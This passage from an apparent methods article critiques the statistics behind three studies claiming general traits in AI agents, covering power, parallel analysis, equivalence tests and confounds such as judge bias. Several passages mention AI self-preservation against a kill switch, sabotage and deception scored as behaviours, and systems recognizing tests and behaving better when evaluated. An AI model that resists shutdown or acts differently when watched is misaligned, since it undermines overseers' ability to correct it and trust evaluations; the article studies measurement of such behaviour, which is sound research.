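Increasing the number of systems from 8 to 24 does not reduce the error, because the power to detect that the tasks share variance grows about as fast as the power to detect that one factor can't explain it. These figures are large-sample approximations and are especially crude for eight systems, so a researcher who intends to claim a single factor should simulate this case with the real design.

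Parallel analysis has the same problem. The true second eigenvalue in this example is 1.29, which is below Krakauer's cutoffs for a second factor with four benchmarks (1.48 for 8 models and 1.30 for 22). *Searching for G*, a study of an intelligence test, warns that parallel analysis based on principal components tends to suggest a single component when the factors are highly correlated. A strong factor can also hide weaker ones, which *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes as shadowing.

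Something like this may have happened with AI benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on 12 capability benchmarks, whose average correlation was 0.79. Bartlett's test decisively rejected the hypothesis that the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and parallel analysis kept one factor. Yet with linear methods, three factors predicted a configuration's score on a held-out economic benchmark modestly better than one factor did, though this reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also notes that the number of factors in such studies depends on the rule for counting them as much as on the data. One study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks found eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the variance explained.

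For a second factor, the right comparison is data with exactly one factor, not data with none. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, does this with the strengths of 12 models across 50 games. Its first factor explained 38% of the variance, above the 33% that factorless data exceeded only 5% of the time. The second explained 16%, against 18% in simulated data with exactly one factor, so it did not count. (The study looked for patterns of strong and weak games that models share, so its correlations run between models across games. The two-step comparison works the same way for tasks.)

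The one-factor comparison is essential when tasks are scored pass or fail. Two tasks of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than an easy one and a hard one, even if the same skill drives them all, and this alone can produce a second large eigenvalue. Ali ran into this problem when comparing 24 models on 391 questions. In simulations with a single skill, the second eigenvalue was typically 28.2, above the theoretical limit of 25.4 for unrelated questions. A researcher who used that limit would have wrongly found a second skill in most of those simulations.

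Ali therefore fitted a one-skill model, simulated data from it, and tested whether the real eigenvalues beyond the first were unusually large. To check the power of this test, Ali added a second skill to 125 science and maths questions in simulated data. The test detected the second skill in over 90% of simulations when it was as strong as the main skill, but in only about 20% when it was half as strong. When there was no second skill, the test still rejected the one-skill model in up to 8.7% of simulations, above the nominal rate of 5%.

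This part of the study is closer to research on dispositions, because each row is a separate model and 24 is a realistic number of models. Each question gives a single noisy 0 or 1, so 125 questions provide less information than 125 averaged task scores. They still provide much more than the two or three tasks that would represent a second trait in most agent studies. Those studies would probably miss a second disposition half as strong as the first.

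The real data gave a marginal result, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 depending on the version of the one-skill model. Ali then kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the result was no longer significant in any of the 24 possible selections. Removing five other models at random left the result significant in all 24 draws. By simulating data with family dependence before the study begins, a researcher can check whether significance is likely to depend on near-duplicates.

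### Scores near 0% or 100%

When most systems nearly always succeed at a task, their scores differ very little, and luck accounts for more of the difference. A simulation that draws scores from a normal distribution leaves out this effect. In every row of the table below, four tasks load 0.7 on a factor and the systems differ by the same amount on the underlying scale; only the difficulty of the tasks changes. The standard deviation of the systems' true success rates is 0.20 when the average rate is 50%, 0.06 when it is 95%, and 0.02 when it is 99%. Power is for the one-sided mean test, calculated with the same approximation as before.

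| Average success rate | Runs per cell | Expected correlation | Power, 8 systems | Power, 24 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 94% |
| 50% | 30 | 0.41 | 78% | 99% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.19 | 37% | 68% |
| 95% | 30 | 0.30 | 59% | 92% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.09 | 18% | 32% |
| 99% | 30 | 0.18 | 36% | 65% |

Average rates of 5% and 1% would give the same results as 95% and 99%. The figures for 99% are too optimistic because scores at that rate are far from normally distributed. With 10 runs per cell, all eight systems would get a perfect score on a given task about half the time, and the task's correlations with other tasks would then be undefined.

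The earlier advice that runs beyond 30 add little therefore doesn't hold for very easy tasks. At a 99% success rate, going from 30 runs to 300 would raise the power with eight systems from 36% to about 64%. Making the task harder would usually take fewer resources. Scores are especially likely to fall near one end of the scale for dispositions that developers train hard for or against, such as refusing dangerous requests.

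Extreme scores can also make the decision rule fail. *Searching for G* notes that items which 80% to 90% of people get right can strongly affect parallel analysis. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Turkish Version of the Induction Compliance Checklist* examines a checklist for rating how children behave while being anaesthetized. On one item, 96.7% to 98.4% of the ratings were the lowest possible score. The parallel analysis suggested three factors but could not run reliably, and the researchers kept a single factor, partly on theoretical grounds. A power simulation should include such failures and count them as the real study would, presumably as "undetermined".

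Hunter and colleagues scored traits from 0 to 100 and applied a logit transformation, which stretches differences near the two ends of the scale. When they tested whether training on one trait affects a second as much as training on the second affects the first, they also excluded some near-zero effects on traits that started at a floor or ceiling, since such traits can move in only one direction. The transformation helps if the differences near the ends are real, but it can't recover differences that ten runs were too few to detect.

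Worku (2018), in *Distance models for analysis of multivariate binary data*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, measured the cost of using a few pass-or-fail indicators. Worku simulated data from two factors with three to eight indicators each and samples of 50 to 3,000, with 100 repetitions per condition. Some indicators were continuous, some had success rates of 40% to 50%, and some had rates of 5% to 15%. These are the results for samples of 50, loadings of about 0.63 to 0.78 and uncorrelated factors:

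| Type of indicator | No convergence, 3 per factor | No convergence, 8 per factor | Score accuracy, 3 per factor | Score accuracy, 8 per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Pass or fail, 40–50% pass | 52% | 7% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pass or fail, 5–15% pass | 67% | 36% | 0.48 | 0.70 |

"Score accuracy" is the correlation between subjects' true and estimated positions on the factor, in the samples where the model could be estimated. With three rarely passed indicators, it was 0.48 in samples of 50 and only 0.59 in samples of 3,000. A larger sample improves the estimates of the loadings, but each subject's position is still estimated from just three pass/fail results.

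Worku also reports power, but only for detecting whether a background variable predicts the factor, which assumes that the factor exists. The thesis therefore doesn't estimate how often a study would detect a factor. Its smallest sample is also twice the size of a large comparison of AI systems. The warning about single runs still applies, because a battery with one run per cell produces data like the two pass-or-fail rows. Averaging 30 runs per cell brings the scores much closer to the continuous row when success rates are moderate.

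## Judging a claim that a general disposition exists

A researcher who reports a general disposition may be claiming that the tasks share variance, that one factor explains all the shared variance, or that this factor is a disposition and extends to untested tasks. Three recent studies of AI systems make such claims, some much better supported by the evidence than others. Everitt and colleagues tested goal-directedness, Petrova and Burden tested alignment, and both teams concluded that systems differ in one fairly general trait. Zhao, Gao and colleagues analysed far more data in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) and found six traits.

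| | Everitt and colleagues | Petrova and Burden | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 8 | 24 | 80 |
| Developers | 3 | 9 | at least 11 |
| Material | 4 block-building tasks | 904 scenarios for 37 behaviours | 27,803 logged runs in 12 task categories |
| Scores | result relative to the system's own skills | 1 to 5, from a language model | 318 measures of actions and wording |
| Evidence of generality | similar rank order on each task | one component with 60.2% of the variance | measures that correlate across tasks |

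### Goal-directedness in eight systems

Everitt and colleagues gave each system four tasks. In Information Gathering, the system measures blocks and stacks the two tallest. In Cognitive Effort, it already knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In Plan and Execute, it must also build those towers, despite random slips and distracting text. In the Combined task, it must measure the blocks as well.

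The goal-directedness formula from the first section puts each result on a scale from 0, the result of acting randomly, to 1, the result of fully using the system's skills. To estimate the full-use result for Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues take the block heights from a real run and add errors that the same system made when estimating heights was its only task. They then pick the two blocks that are tallest with these errors included and record their true combined height. They repeat this 10,000 times.

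The paper's case for a general trait is that the systems rank in roughly the same order on all four tasks. It reports no correlations between tasks and no measure of agreement in the main text or the technical appendices. Its confidence intervals cover variation between runs but not between systems.

The usual measure of agreement between several rankings is Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

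Here *m* is the number of tasks and *n* the number of systems. A system's total is the sum of its ranks over all the tasks, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. *W* is 1 if every task gives the same order, and it averages 1/*m* if the orders are unrelated. The mean rank correlation between tasks is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1).

In the invented table of five systems and four tasks from the first section, the rank totals are 8, 7, 10.5, 16 and 18.5. Their average is 12, so *S* is 101.5 and *W* is 0.63, or 0.65 after a correction for ties. The agreement is significant if *m*(*n* − 1)*W* exceeds the chi-square cutoff with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the statistic is 10.4 and the cutoff is 9.5, so the agreement is significant, although none of the six correlations was significant individually.

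For four tasks and eight systems the cutoff is 14.07, so *W* must reach 14.07/28, or about 0.50, which is equivalent to a mean rank correlation of about 0.34. The exact threshold is slightly lower. Eight systems in "roughly the same" order could well reach that. But Everitt and colleagues dropped systems from tasks those systems failed to understand, and if only six had completed all four tasks, the threshold would be 0.55. Their charts list the systems by Cognitive Effort score and use the other tasks to break ties. Because several systems tied with full marks on Cognitive Effort, this ordering probably makes the agreement look a little better than it is.

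The bigger problem is that the test assumes independent tasks, and these tasks overlap:

| Task | Measuring | Choosing a configuration | Building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | yes | | |
| Cognitive Effort | | yes | |
| Plan and Execute | | yes | yes |
| Combined | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose there is no general goal-directedness. Systems differ in how willing they are to measure, to think through configurations and to build carefully, but these three tendencies are unrelated, and each task score is just the sum of the tendencies the task requires. The Combined task then correlates at 0.58 with both Information Gathering and Cognitive Effort, and at 0.82 with Plan and Execute. Cognitive Effort and Plan and Execute correlate at 0.71, and the other two pairs at zero. The mean correlation is 0.45 and *W* is about 0.58, well above the threshold. If half of each score were specific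 to its task, the mean correlation would still be 0.22.

The scoring also links the tasks, because the full-use result for three of the four uses the same estimates of how well a system generates, evaluates and selects configurations. The made-up system described earlier builds a 16 cm tower when random stacking gives 15 cm and full use of its skills would give 17 cm, so its score is 0.5. If the skill tests happened to underrate it and put the full-use result at 16.5 cm, its score would be 0.67, and the same error would inflate its scores on the other tasks that use those tests.

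Two of the six pairs share no subtask, so their correlations are the ones to look at: Information Gathering with Cognitive Effort, and Information Gathering with Plan and Execute. With eight systems, the average of these two correlations would have to exceed about 0.57 to be significant in a one-sided test, assuming that Cognitive Effort correlates with Plan and Execute at 0.7.

Everitt and colleagues have some evidence from outside the four tasks. They had systems build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell partway through construction, and recorded whether the systems tried again. The results matched the goal-directedness order "except for the Gemini models". Three of the eight systems were Gemini models, and with the other five, a two-sided test would be significant only if the orders matched perfectly. The researchers also gave systems the single task of estimating a block's height and counted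 how often each system measured it. The median count matched the order except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the mean count showed much less of a trend. They prefer the median because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action.

So the published evidence does not settle any of the three claims, though shared variance seems likely. The finding that holds up is that each individual model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. This does not depend on any correlation across systems. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the assumption of an intrinsic property only "partially verified".

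### Alignment in 24 systems

Petrova and Burden put systems under pressure in conversations, for example by having a user claim startup experience to get a bad business plan approved. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the responses. Petrova and Burden averaged the scores for each of 37 behaviours and calculated the principal components, which are the weighted combinations of behaviours that vary most across systems. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. The correlations between behaviours had a mean of 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive.

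The paper acknowledges that 24 systems are few for 37 behaviours, but argues that several indicators converge: the positive correlations, the dominant first component, parallel analysis, and an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.978. These are mostly the same evidence restated, because the mean correlation of 0.54 is enough to predict both alpha and the first component's share of the variance fairly closely. For 37 behaviours, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an alpha of 0.978, and if every correlation were exactly 0.54, the first component would have 55% of the variance.

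The mean correlation is hard to dismiss, even after allowing for similarities between systems from the same developer. About 78% of the variance in the published overall scores lies between developers. For example, the three Anthropic models score 4.33 to 4.66 and the three Mistral models score 2.92 to 3.16. The rough correction for families therefore counts the 24 systems as about ten independent ones. The 95% interval for the mean correlation would then be about 0.30 to 0.78, so the verdict on shared variance is "present".

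The evidence for a single factor is weaker. Parallel analysis kept one component because only the first eigenvalue, 22.28, exceeded its cutoff from random data. Testing for a second factor requires comparing the second eigenvalue with the value expected from one-factor data. By a rough calculation from the published loadings, that value would typically be about 2.4 and would exceed 2.8 about 5% of the time. The observed value of 2.9 is borderline, and the calculation is too crude to settle whether there is a second factor.

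Keeping one component isn't enough, because one factor can dominate without accounting for all the correlation between tests. In a much larger study of abilities, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests whose mean correlation was 0.73. Parallel analysis suggested one dimension there too, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker-Lewis index of 0.814 (0.95 or more is conventionally acceptable), and two factors were not much better at 0.870. Their final model had a general factor with 65.6% of the variance, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra correlations between pairs of tests. Petrova and Burden could not have run the same maximum likelihood test of fit, because they had fewer systems than behaviours.

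The number of behaviours also overstates the battery's breadth. The 37 include both "deception" and "deception resistance", both "privacy" and "privacy protection", and both "long-horizon sabotage" and "long-horizon sabotage resistance". Eight concern manipulation, and these load 0.91 on average.

The results don't establish that self-preservation is an exception to the general pattern. It loaded −0.113 on the first component, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be opposed to general alignment. But with 24 systems, the interval for that loading is about −0.49 to 0.30, which includes zero. The study's strongest negative correlation, −0.26 between self-preservation and refusing harmful system prompts, isn't significant either.

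Petrova and Burden also seem to have read the sign backwards when they write that better-behaved systems show reduced self-preserving behaviour. In their example scenario, a user asks the model whether it would like people to remove its kill switch, and an answer that firmly supports keeping the switch scores 5. A high score therefore means *less* self-preservation, and a negative loading would mean that the better-behaved systems do slightly worse on these scenarios. It would be safer to conclude that the data from 24 systems show no clear relationship between the general factor and self-preservation.

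### Six traits in 80 systems

Zhao and colleagues collected logs of agents working on 21 public benchmarks rather than writing their own tasks. They grouped the benchmarks into 12 categories, such as web browsing and software engineering, and sampled 27,803 runs. Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step (planning, reasoning, executing and so on), which gave 211 measures of action. A word-counting program supplied 107 measures of wording. The researchers adjusted every measure for the task category and the scaffold.

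A measure had to pass three filters to count as a possible trait. It had to give similar results in two halves of the same model's runs, with a reliability of at least 0.7, which 179 of the 318 measures did. Its average correlation across task categories had to be at least 0.3, which left 118. Finally, at least 10% of its remaining variance had to lie between models, which left 79.

Factor analysis of the surviving measures gave two factors for actions, planful and deliberate, and four for wording, which Zhao and colleagues call talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. The names suggest broader traits than the measures capture. A "responsible" model uses words such as *we*, *you*, *please* and *thanks*, and a "talkative" one writes in full sentences, even if it writes only a few.

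This method's filters could have rejected every trait, since 61 of the 179 measures that were stable within a task failed the test across tasks. It would help to know how many measures would survive if there were no traits to find. Zhao and colleagues could estimate this by shuffling the model names within each task category and rerunning everything, but they report no such check.

Selecting measures by their observed correlation across tasks also makes the 
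correlations of the selected measures look higher than they are. A measure whose true correlation is 0.25 is included if noise raises it to 0.31 and excluded if noise lowers it. Choosing the measures using data from half of the developers and testing them on the other half would remove this bias.

After the filters, at least one factor was almost certain to appear, because the measures overlap by definition and would correlate whatever the agents were like. For example, the action measures include planning as a share of all behaviour, its share in the early, middle and late thirds of a run, and the probability that planning follows planning. Similarly, the word count for "total pronouns" includes "personal pronouns", which include "I".

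The method was also unlikely to find a single general factor. Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and wording separately, so no factor could span both. They then used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and redistributes the explained variance so that each measure loads mainly on one factor. After rotation, the planful and deliberate factors explain 43% and 35% of the variance in the action measures, but all 31 measures load in the same direction on both factors. Undoing the rotation with the published loadings gives one factor that explains about 70% of the variance and another that explains about 8%.

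That is similar to the 60.2% and 7.8% split in the alignment study, from which Petrova and Burden concluded that there was one general trait. The rotated and unrotated solutions fit the action data equally well. In the unrotated solution, the large factor is roughly how much planning and reasoning a system writes down compared with executing steps, and the small factor separates planners from reasoners. The conclusion "six traits, not one" therefore depends partly on how the factors are presented, although parallel analysis did support keeping the second action factor.

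To check stability, Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 task categories in turn and repeated the whole procedure. The two action factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least 0.97. The wording factors were less stable. Their number varied from three to six, and the congruence of the absolutist factor fell to 0.61 without software engineering. The repetitions show that no single category produced the action factors, but they all used largely the same systems, and none tested whether a model's score predicts its behaviour in the category left out.

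Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the published scores under two names, one with a release date and one without. If both are the same model, this is an accidental retest, and the two scores on each factor should agree. They differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors and by 3.0 on the absolutist factor. Two randomly chosen models would typically differ by about 1.1.

Many of these measures show shared variance across tasks, with some allowance for selection. The study didn't test whether a single factor accounts for all of it.

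### What else could produce a common factor

General capability is the most obvious alternative explanation for a general factor. Petrova and Burden compared their general score with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many ability benchmarks, for the 19 systems that had an index value. They found a correlation of 0.72 and conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. With 19 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.40 to 0.89, so the explained share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

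Even so, capability as the index measures it probably doesn't fully explain why the behaviours correlate. If capability affects them only through the general factor, holding capability constant would lower their mean correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36. The remaining correlation would be 0.50 at one end of the interval and 0.20 at the other. But an index of mathematics and coding may miss the ability that matters here, such as recognising what a scripted user is trying to do. Ability can also affect the behaviour scores, because the scoring guide gives the top score to a response that handles the situation perfectly and is helpful.

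Release date is an easy stand-in for capability. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each ability benchmark over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Across 19 models, this reduced the first component's share of variance from 90% to 77%. So newer models being better at everything did not fully explain even the ability factor.

A small study can seldom afford this kind of adjustment. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.49 and each correlates at 0.60 with capability. The correlation with capability held constant is

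$$\frac{0.49 - 0.60^2}{1 - 0.60^2} = 0.20$$

With eight systems, the 95% interval for the correlation that remains after adjusting for capability is about −0.65 to 0.83. If each task correlated at 0.70 with capability, no correlation would remain. The skill tests of Everitt and colleagues suit a small study better because they adjust each system by its own skills, which avoids estimating a regression across systems. But they require extra tests (five for the four tasks) and introduce the shared errors described above.

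Adjusting for capability will also hide a real difference in disposition if developers have made their newer systems both more capable and better disposed.

Using the same judge to score every trait can also create a factor. If a language model judge favors careful, well-organized answers, it may give the systems that write them higher marks on honesty, privacy and everything else. Petrova and Burden compared their judge's scores with the average human score on 50 scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.84. They also compared them with the scores of two other AI judges on about 450 transcripts, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.77. After adjusting for how generously each judge scores, the judge's bias towards other Claude models was only 0.01 points.

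These checks rule out plain favouritism but not a preference that all the judges share. The judge and the human raters also often gave different reasons for the same verdict, and they agreed very little on which specific faults a response showed (F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect).

Researchers can separate the judge's effect from the trait by correlating one behaviour as scored by one judge with another behaviour as scored by a different judge. If correlations average 0.54 within a judge and 0.35 across judges, about 0.19 of the within-judge correlation comes from the judge. The 450 transcripts are too few for this, since 24 systems and 37 behaviours make 888 combinations. The method is easy to apply in a study of eight systems and four tasks, because a second judge can score the existing transcripts. To control for preferences the judges share, at least one task needs a score that no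 judge can influence, such as whether the agent deleted a file it was told to keep.

The annotator used by Zhao and colleagues is more worrying because its labels agreed only weakly with a human's on 56 steps (a pooled kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, and the two action factors are based on these labels. The annotator may be consistently measuring something other than planning, and the factors would still look stable if it were.

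The contents of the logs can also affect scores. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of models such as o3, so any plans made there would be missing from the logs, and 15 of the 18 OpenAI models score below average on planfulness. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain these low scores, since GPT-4.1 has none and scores −1.10. Testing for an effect of format requires presenting each task in two formats, which doubles the number of tasks and is rarely practical in a small battery.

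Systems may also recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose some systems recognize tests more often than others, each task score correlates at 0.7 with the rate of recognition, and nothing else links the scores. Every pair of tasks would then correlate at 0.49, and a one-factor model would fit these correlations perfectly, with test recognition as the factor.

None of the three studies rules this out. Petrova and Burden measure a behaviour called "evaluation awareness", on which every system scored at least 4.4 out of 5. But the score reflects whether a system behaves appropriately when it is aware of the test, not how often it is aware. People rated the scenarios 3.9 out of 5 for both plausibility and naturalness, but a language model may process them differently. Zhao and colleagues describe their runs as "in the wild", but every run comes from a benchmark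 or a similar test collection.

A small study can ask each system after every run whether the situation seemed like a test, and can search its reasoning for signs that it suspected one. Neither method is reliable, since a system may suspect a test without mentioning it. A stronger design is to add a second version of each task with the artificial details removed and check whether the correlations persist among those versions, though this again doubles the size of the battery.

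Common training by developers is the hardest rival explanation to deal with. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could be an artefact of developers applying similar training to many objectives. Some developers may work hard on honesty, privacy and resisting manipulation as separate projects, while others neglect all three. The scores would then rise and fall together even if nothing inside any one system linked them. But if training gives a system a general tendency to behave well, that tendency is real, and training is its cause rather than a rival explanation.

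More tasks of the same kind can't distinguish between these two explanations. More developers would improve precision, but both explanations predict the correlation between developers. Comparing models from the same developer would remove differences between developers, but it would leave little variance to analyze in the alignment study, where only about a fifth of the variance in overall scores lies within developers. For the planful factor of Zhao and colleagues, the same calculation from the published scores gives about half.

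The most direct test is to train one behaviour in one model and see whether the others change, as Hunter and colleagues did with their 24 traits. This requires access to the model's training but not a large battery. Prompts can be used to run a similar test without training. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, and its performance on Information Gathering rose or fell accordingly. Measuring the effect on all four tasks would have shown whether one instruction changes performance on all of them together. Even if it did, the prompt might be changing how the model interprets the instructions rather than any lasting disposition.

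### Predicting tasks outside the battery

If a disposition is general, it should predict behaviour on tasks that weren't used to measure it. Petrova and Burden suggest, without testing either idea, that a model's general alignment score might predict its performance on new behaviours and that future evaluations could rely on fewer behaviours.

A first test is to leave one task out of an existing battery and predict it from the rest, but the result largely follows from the correlations between tasks, so a success would add little. By the formula for a battery's total, the total of 36 behaviours with a mean correlation of 0.54 should correlate at about 0.73 with a 37th. For planning as a share of behaviour, Zhao and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.52 across task categories, so a model's average over 11 categories should correlate at about 0.69 with its result in the twelfth. These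 predictions are still worth checking, because a category that falls well below them would mark a limit of the trait.

A stronger test uses held-out tasks that come from other people, run in different software and have a different judge, so that whatever predicts the results is unlikely to be a shared tool or a judge's preferences. Everitt and colleagues would learn more from even five tasks outside the blocks world than from five more block-stacking tasks, because all tasks in the blocks world use the same commands and report results in the same way.

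The prediction also has to be more accurate than simpler ones. If the general alignment score correlates at 0.72 with the capability index and at 0.73 with a typical behaviour, then the index alone should correlate with that behaviour at about 0.53. A correlation of 0.5 between the alignment score and a new task would therefore not be evidence of a disposition. Researchers should compare the score's predictions with those based on capability, release date and the average of the developer's other models. If the score adds no accuracy to these predictions, there is no reason to believe in a separate trait.

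With eight systems and four tasks, predicting scores on one task from scores on the other three is hardly a separate test from checking whether the tasks correlate. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.49, the sum of three tasks should correlate with the fourth at about 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.92. Predicting each task in turn gives four such results, but all of them depend on the same six correlations.

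Researchers can learn more from a small battery by testing its predictions on new systems, which developers release every month. They can publish the scoring rule and predictions now, then test them on the next 20 systems released, using a task that nobody has yet run. A correlation of 0.60 across those systems would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, or wider if many of them came from the same developers.

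## Testing a claim that no general disposition exists

A non-significant correlation may mean only that the study was too small. *Traditional and bayesian approaches for testing mean equivalence* (Hoyda, Counsell and Cribbie, 2019) therefore calls it inappropriate to declare two variables unrelated just because a test did not reject a correlation of zero. To support that claim, a researcher has to show that the true correlation is too small to matter.

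### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption to an ordinary test. The researcher assumes that the correlation *is* large enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict this. According to the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, psychologists looked to such tests during the replication crisis, when they wanted to publish informative null results. The usual version is called two one-sided tests:

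1. Before seeing the data, choose the smallest correlation that would matter, for example 0.3.
2. Test whether the true correlation is below 0.3.
3. Test whether it is above −0.3.
4. Conclude that the correlation is negligible only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. If the whole interval lies above 0.3, the verdict is "present", and if it includes 0.3, the verdict is "undetermined".

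Suppose two tasks have an observed correlation of zero across eight systems. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645/√5 = 0.736 each way on Fisher's scale, which converts to correlations from −0.63 to 0.63. So even this result would not rule out a correlation of 0.6, which two tasks would have if each loaded 0.77 on a general factor.

The table gives the number of independent systems a two-task study needs, calculated with the same formula. A study with fewer systems than the number in the third column can't pass the test, whatever its results.

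| Smallest correlation that matters | Equal loadings that produce it | Systems needed to pass if observed *r* is 0 | Systems needed for 80% power if true *r* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 12 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 32 | 93 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 69 | 212 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 272 | 854 |

In *Detecting a lack of association*, Goertzen and Cribbie compared three tests of this kind and also concluded that they need large, sometimes very large, samples.

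A correlation can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. If 500 systems gave a correlation of 0.12, the 90% interval would be 0.05 to 0.19. This interval excludes zero, so the tasks would share some variance, but it is entirely below 0.3, so the correlation would be negligible to a researcher who had chosen 0.3 as the smallest correlation that matters.

### The smallest correlation that matters

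The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose the bound. For AI agents, a sensible start is to ask how someone would use the scores.

Suppose a company has tested two systems on one task and wants to know which will do better on another. If scores are roughly normal and the tasks correlate at *r*, the system that won on the first task will also win on the second with probability

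$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The probability is 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. If a probability of 60% wouldn't affect the company's choice, 0.3 is a reasonable bound on the correlation.

This bound would be a bad one for a regulator who wants to know how systems behave on average over many tasks. Weak correlations add up, as they did in the schoolchildren's honesty tests, so even a correlation of 0.1 may be too large to ignore.

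It also helps to convert the bound on the correlations into a factor loading, which is the square root of the bound if the tasks load equally. A researcher who treats correlations below 0.3 as negligible dismisses any factor with loadings below 0.55, even one that accounts for 29% of the variance in every task. A bound of 0.1 lowers the cutoff to a loading of 0.32, or 10% of the variance.

Researchers will not find 854 independent AI systems, so they will be tempted to choose a wide bound. They should therefore fix and justify the bound before seeing the data. Otherwise, a researcher with eight systems and a correlation of zero could set the bound at 0.65 and report that the tasks are unrelated.

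### Pooling the correlations

A study with four tasks can do much better by testing the mean of its six correlations. A general factor should make them positive on the whole, so it is enough to test whether the mean is below 0.3. If every true correlation were 0.3, the mean would have a standard error of 0.205 with eight systems, by the variance formula from the section on power. The researcher can therefore rule out a mean of 0.3 or more only if the observed mean is below 0.3 − 1.645 × 0.205 = −0.04.

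| Tasks | Systems | Observed mean must be below | Power if true correlations are 0 | Power if they are 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | −0.04 | 40% | 22% |
| 4 | 18 | 0.08 | 80% | 44% |
| 4 | 24 | 0.11 | 91% | 55% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.05 | 74% | 31% |
| 8 | 18 | 0.14 | over 99% | 70% |

With four tasks, 18 systems are enough to rule out a mean correlation of 0.3, whereas a single pair of tasks requires 93. Testing in only one direction would reduce the 93 to 68, and pooling the pairs accounts for the rest of the difference.

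These figures are large-sample approximations, so they are crude for eight systems. Shuffling the scores can't provide a better cutoff, because it produces data with correlations of zero and the test requires data with correlations of 0.3. The researcher should instead simulate data with correlations of 0.3 and take the 5th percentile of the means. The figures also assume that the systems are independent, so a study with several models per developer needs more systems.

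Pooling assumes the correlations are about equal. If two of the four tasks load 0.8 on a factor and the other two don't depend on it, one correlation is 0.64 and the other five are zero, so the mean is 0.11. With 24 systems, a researcher would call the mean correlation negligible about half the time. That would be a fair conclusion about a *general* factor, but the researcher would be wrong to add that no two tasks have anything in common.

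Pooling also fails when loadings have opposite signs, because positive and negative correlations cancel. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives an example from 56 language models that took a battery of personality and risk measures designed for people. Many of these measures contain reversed items. For neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. People who agree with the first kind of item tend to disagree with the second, so across people the average answers to the two kinds correlated at −0.82. Across the language models they correlated at +0.68, because some models favoured high numbers and others low numbers regardless of the item's content.

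Meyer and colleagues estimate that this response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the five personality traits. On a balanced questionnaire, where half the items are reversed, the bias raises a model's score on one half and lowers it on the other once the reversed items are rescored. The mean correlation between items was 0.61 on measures with few or no reversed items but close to zero on balanced ones. A researcher who pooled the correlations from a balanced measure would therefore find almost no shared variance, even though a single variable, the response bias rather than the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure, dominates the data.

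One remedy is to require every pair of tasks to pass its own equivalence test. But with four unrelated tasks and a bound of 0.3, a study needs about 149 systems to have an 80% chance that all six pairs pass.

### Equivalence tests of model fit

Researchers can also apply the idea to a whole factor model. In *Assessing Structural Equation Models by Equivalence Testing With Adjusted Fit Indexes*, Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2016) point out that ordinary tests are good for rejecting a model, but researchers usually want to find one they can use. In an equivalence test of fit, the researcher assumes that the model is wrong by at least a stated amount and accepts the model only if the chi-square statistic is so small that it would be unlikely under that assumption.

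The usual measure of how wrong a model is, RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation), is the misfit per degree of freedom, on a square-root scale. It is 0 for a perfect model, and researchers often treat values up to 0.08 as acceptable. To show that the RMSEA is below a bound ε, chi-square must be below the 5th percentile of a noncentral chi-square distribution with noncentrality

$$(N-1) \times df \times \varepsilon^2$$

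which is the distribution it would have if the RMSEA were exactly ε.

This test has almost no power in a small study when the one-factor model covers four tasks, which leaves two degrees of freedom. With eight systems and an RMSEA bound of 0.08, chi-square must be below 0.107 for the model to pass. If the one-factor model were exactly true, it would pass about 5% of the time, about the same as the test's error rate. With 24 systems it would pass 6% of the time, and 80% power would require about 800 systems.

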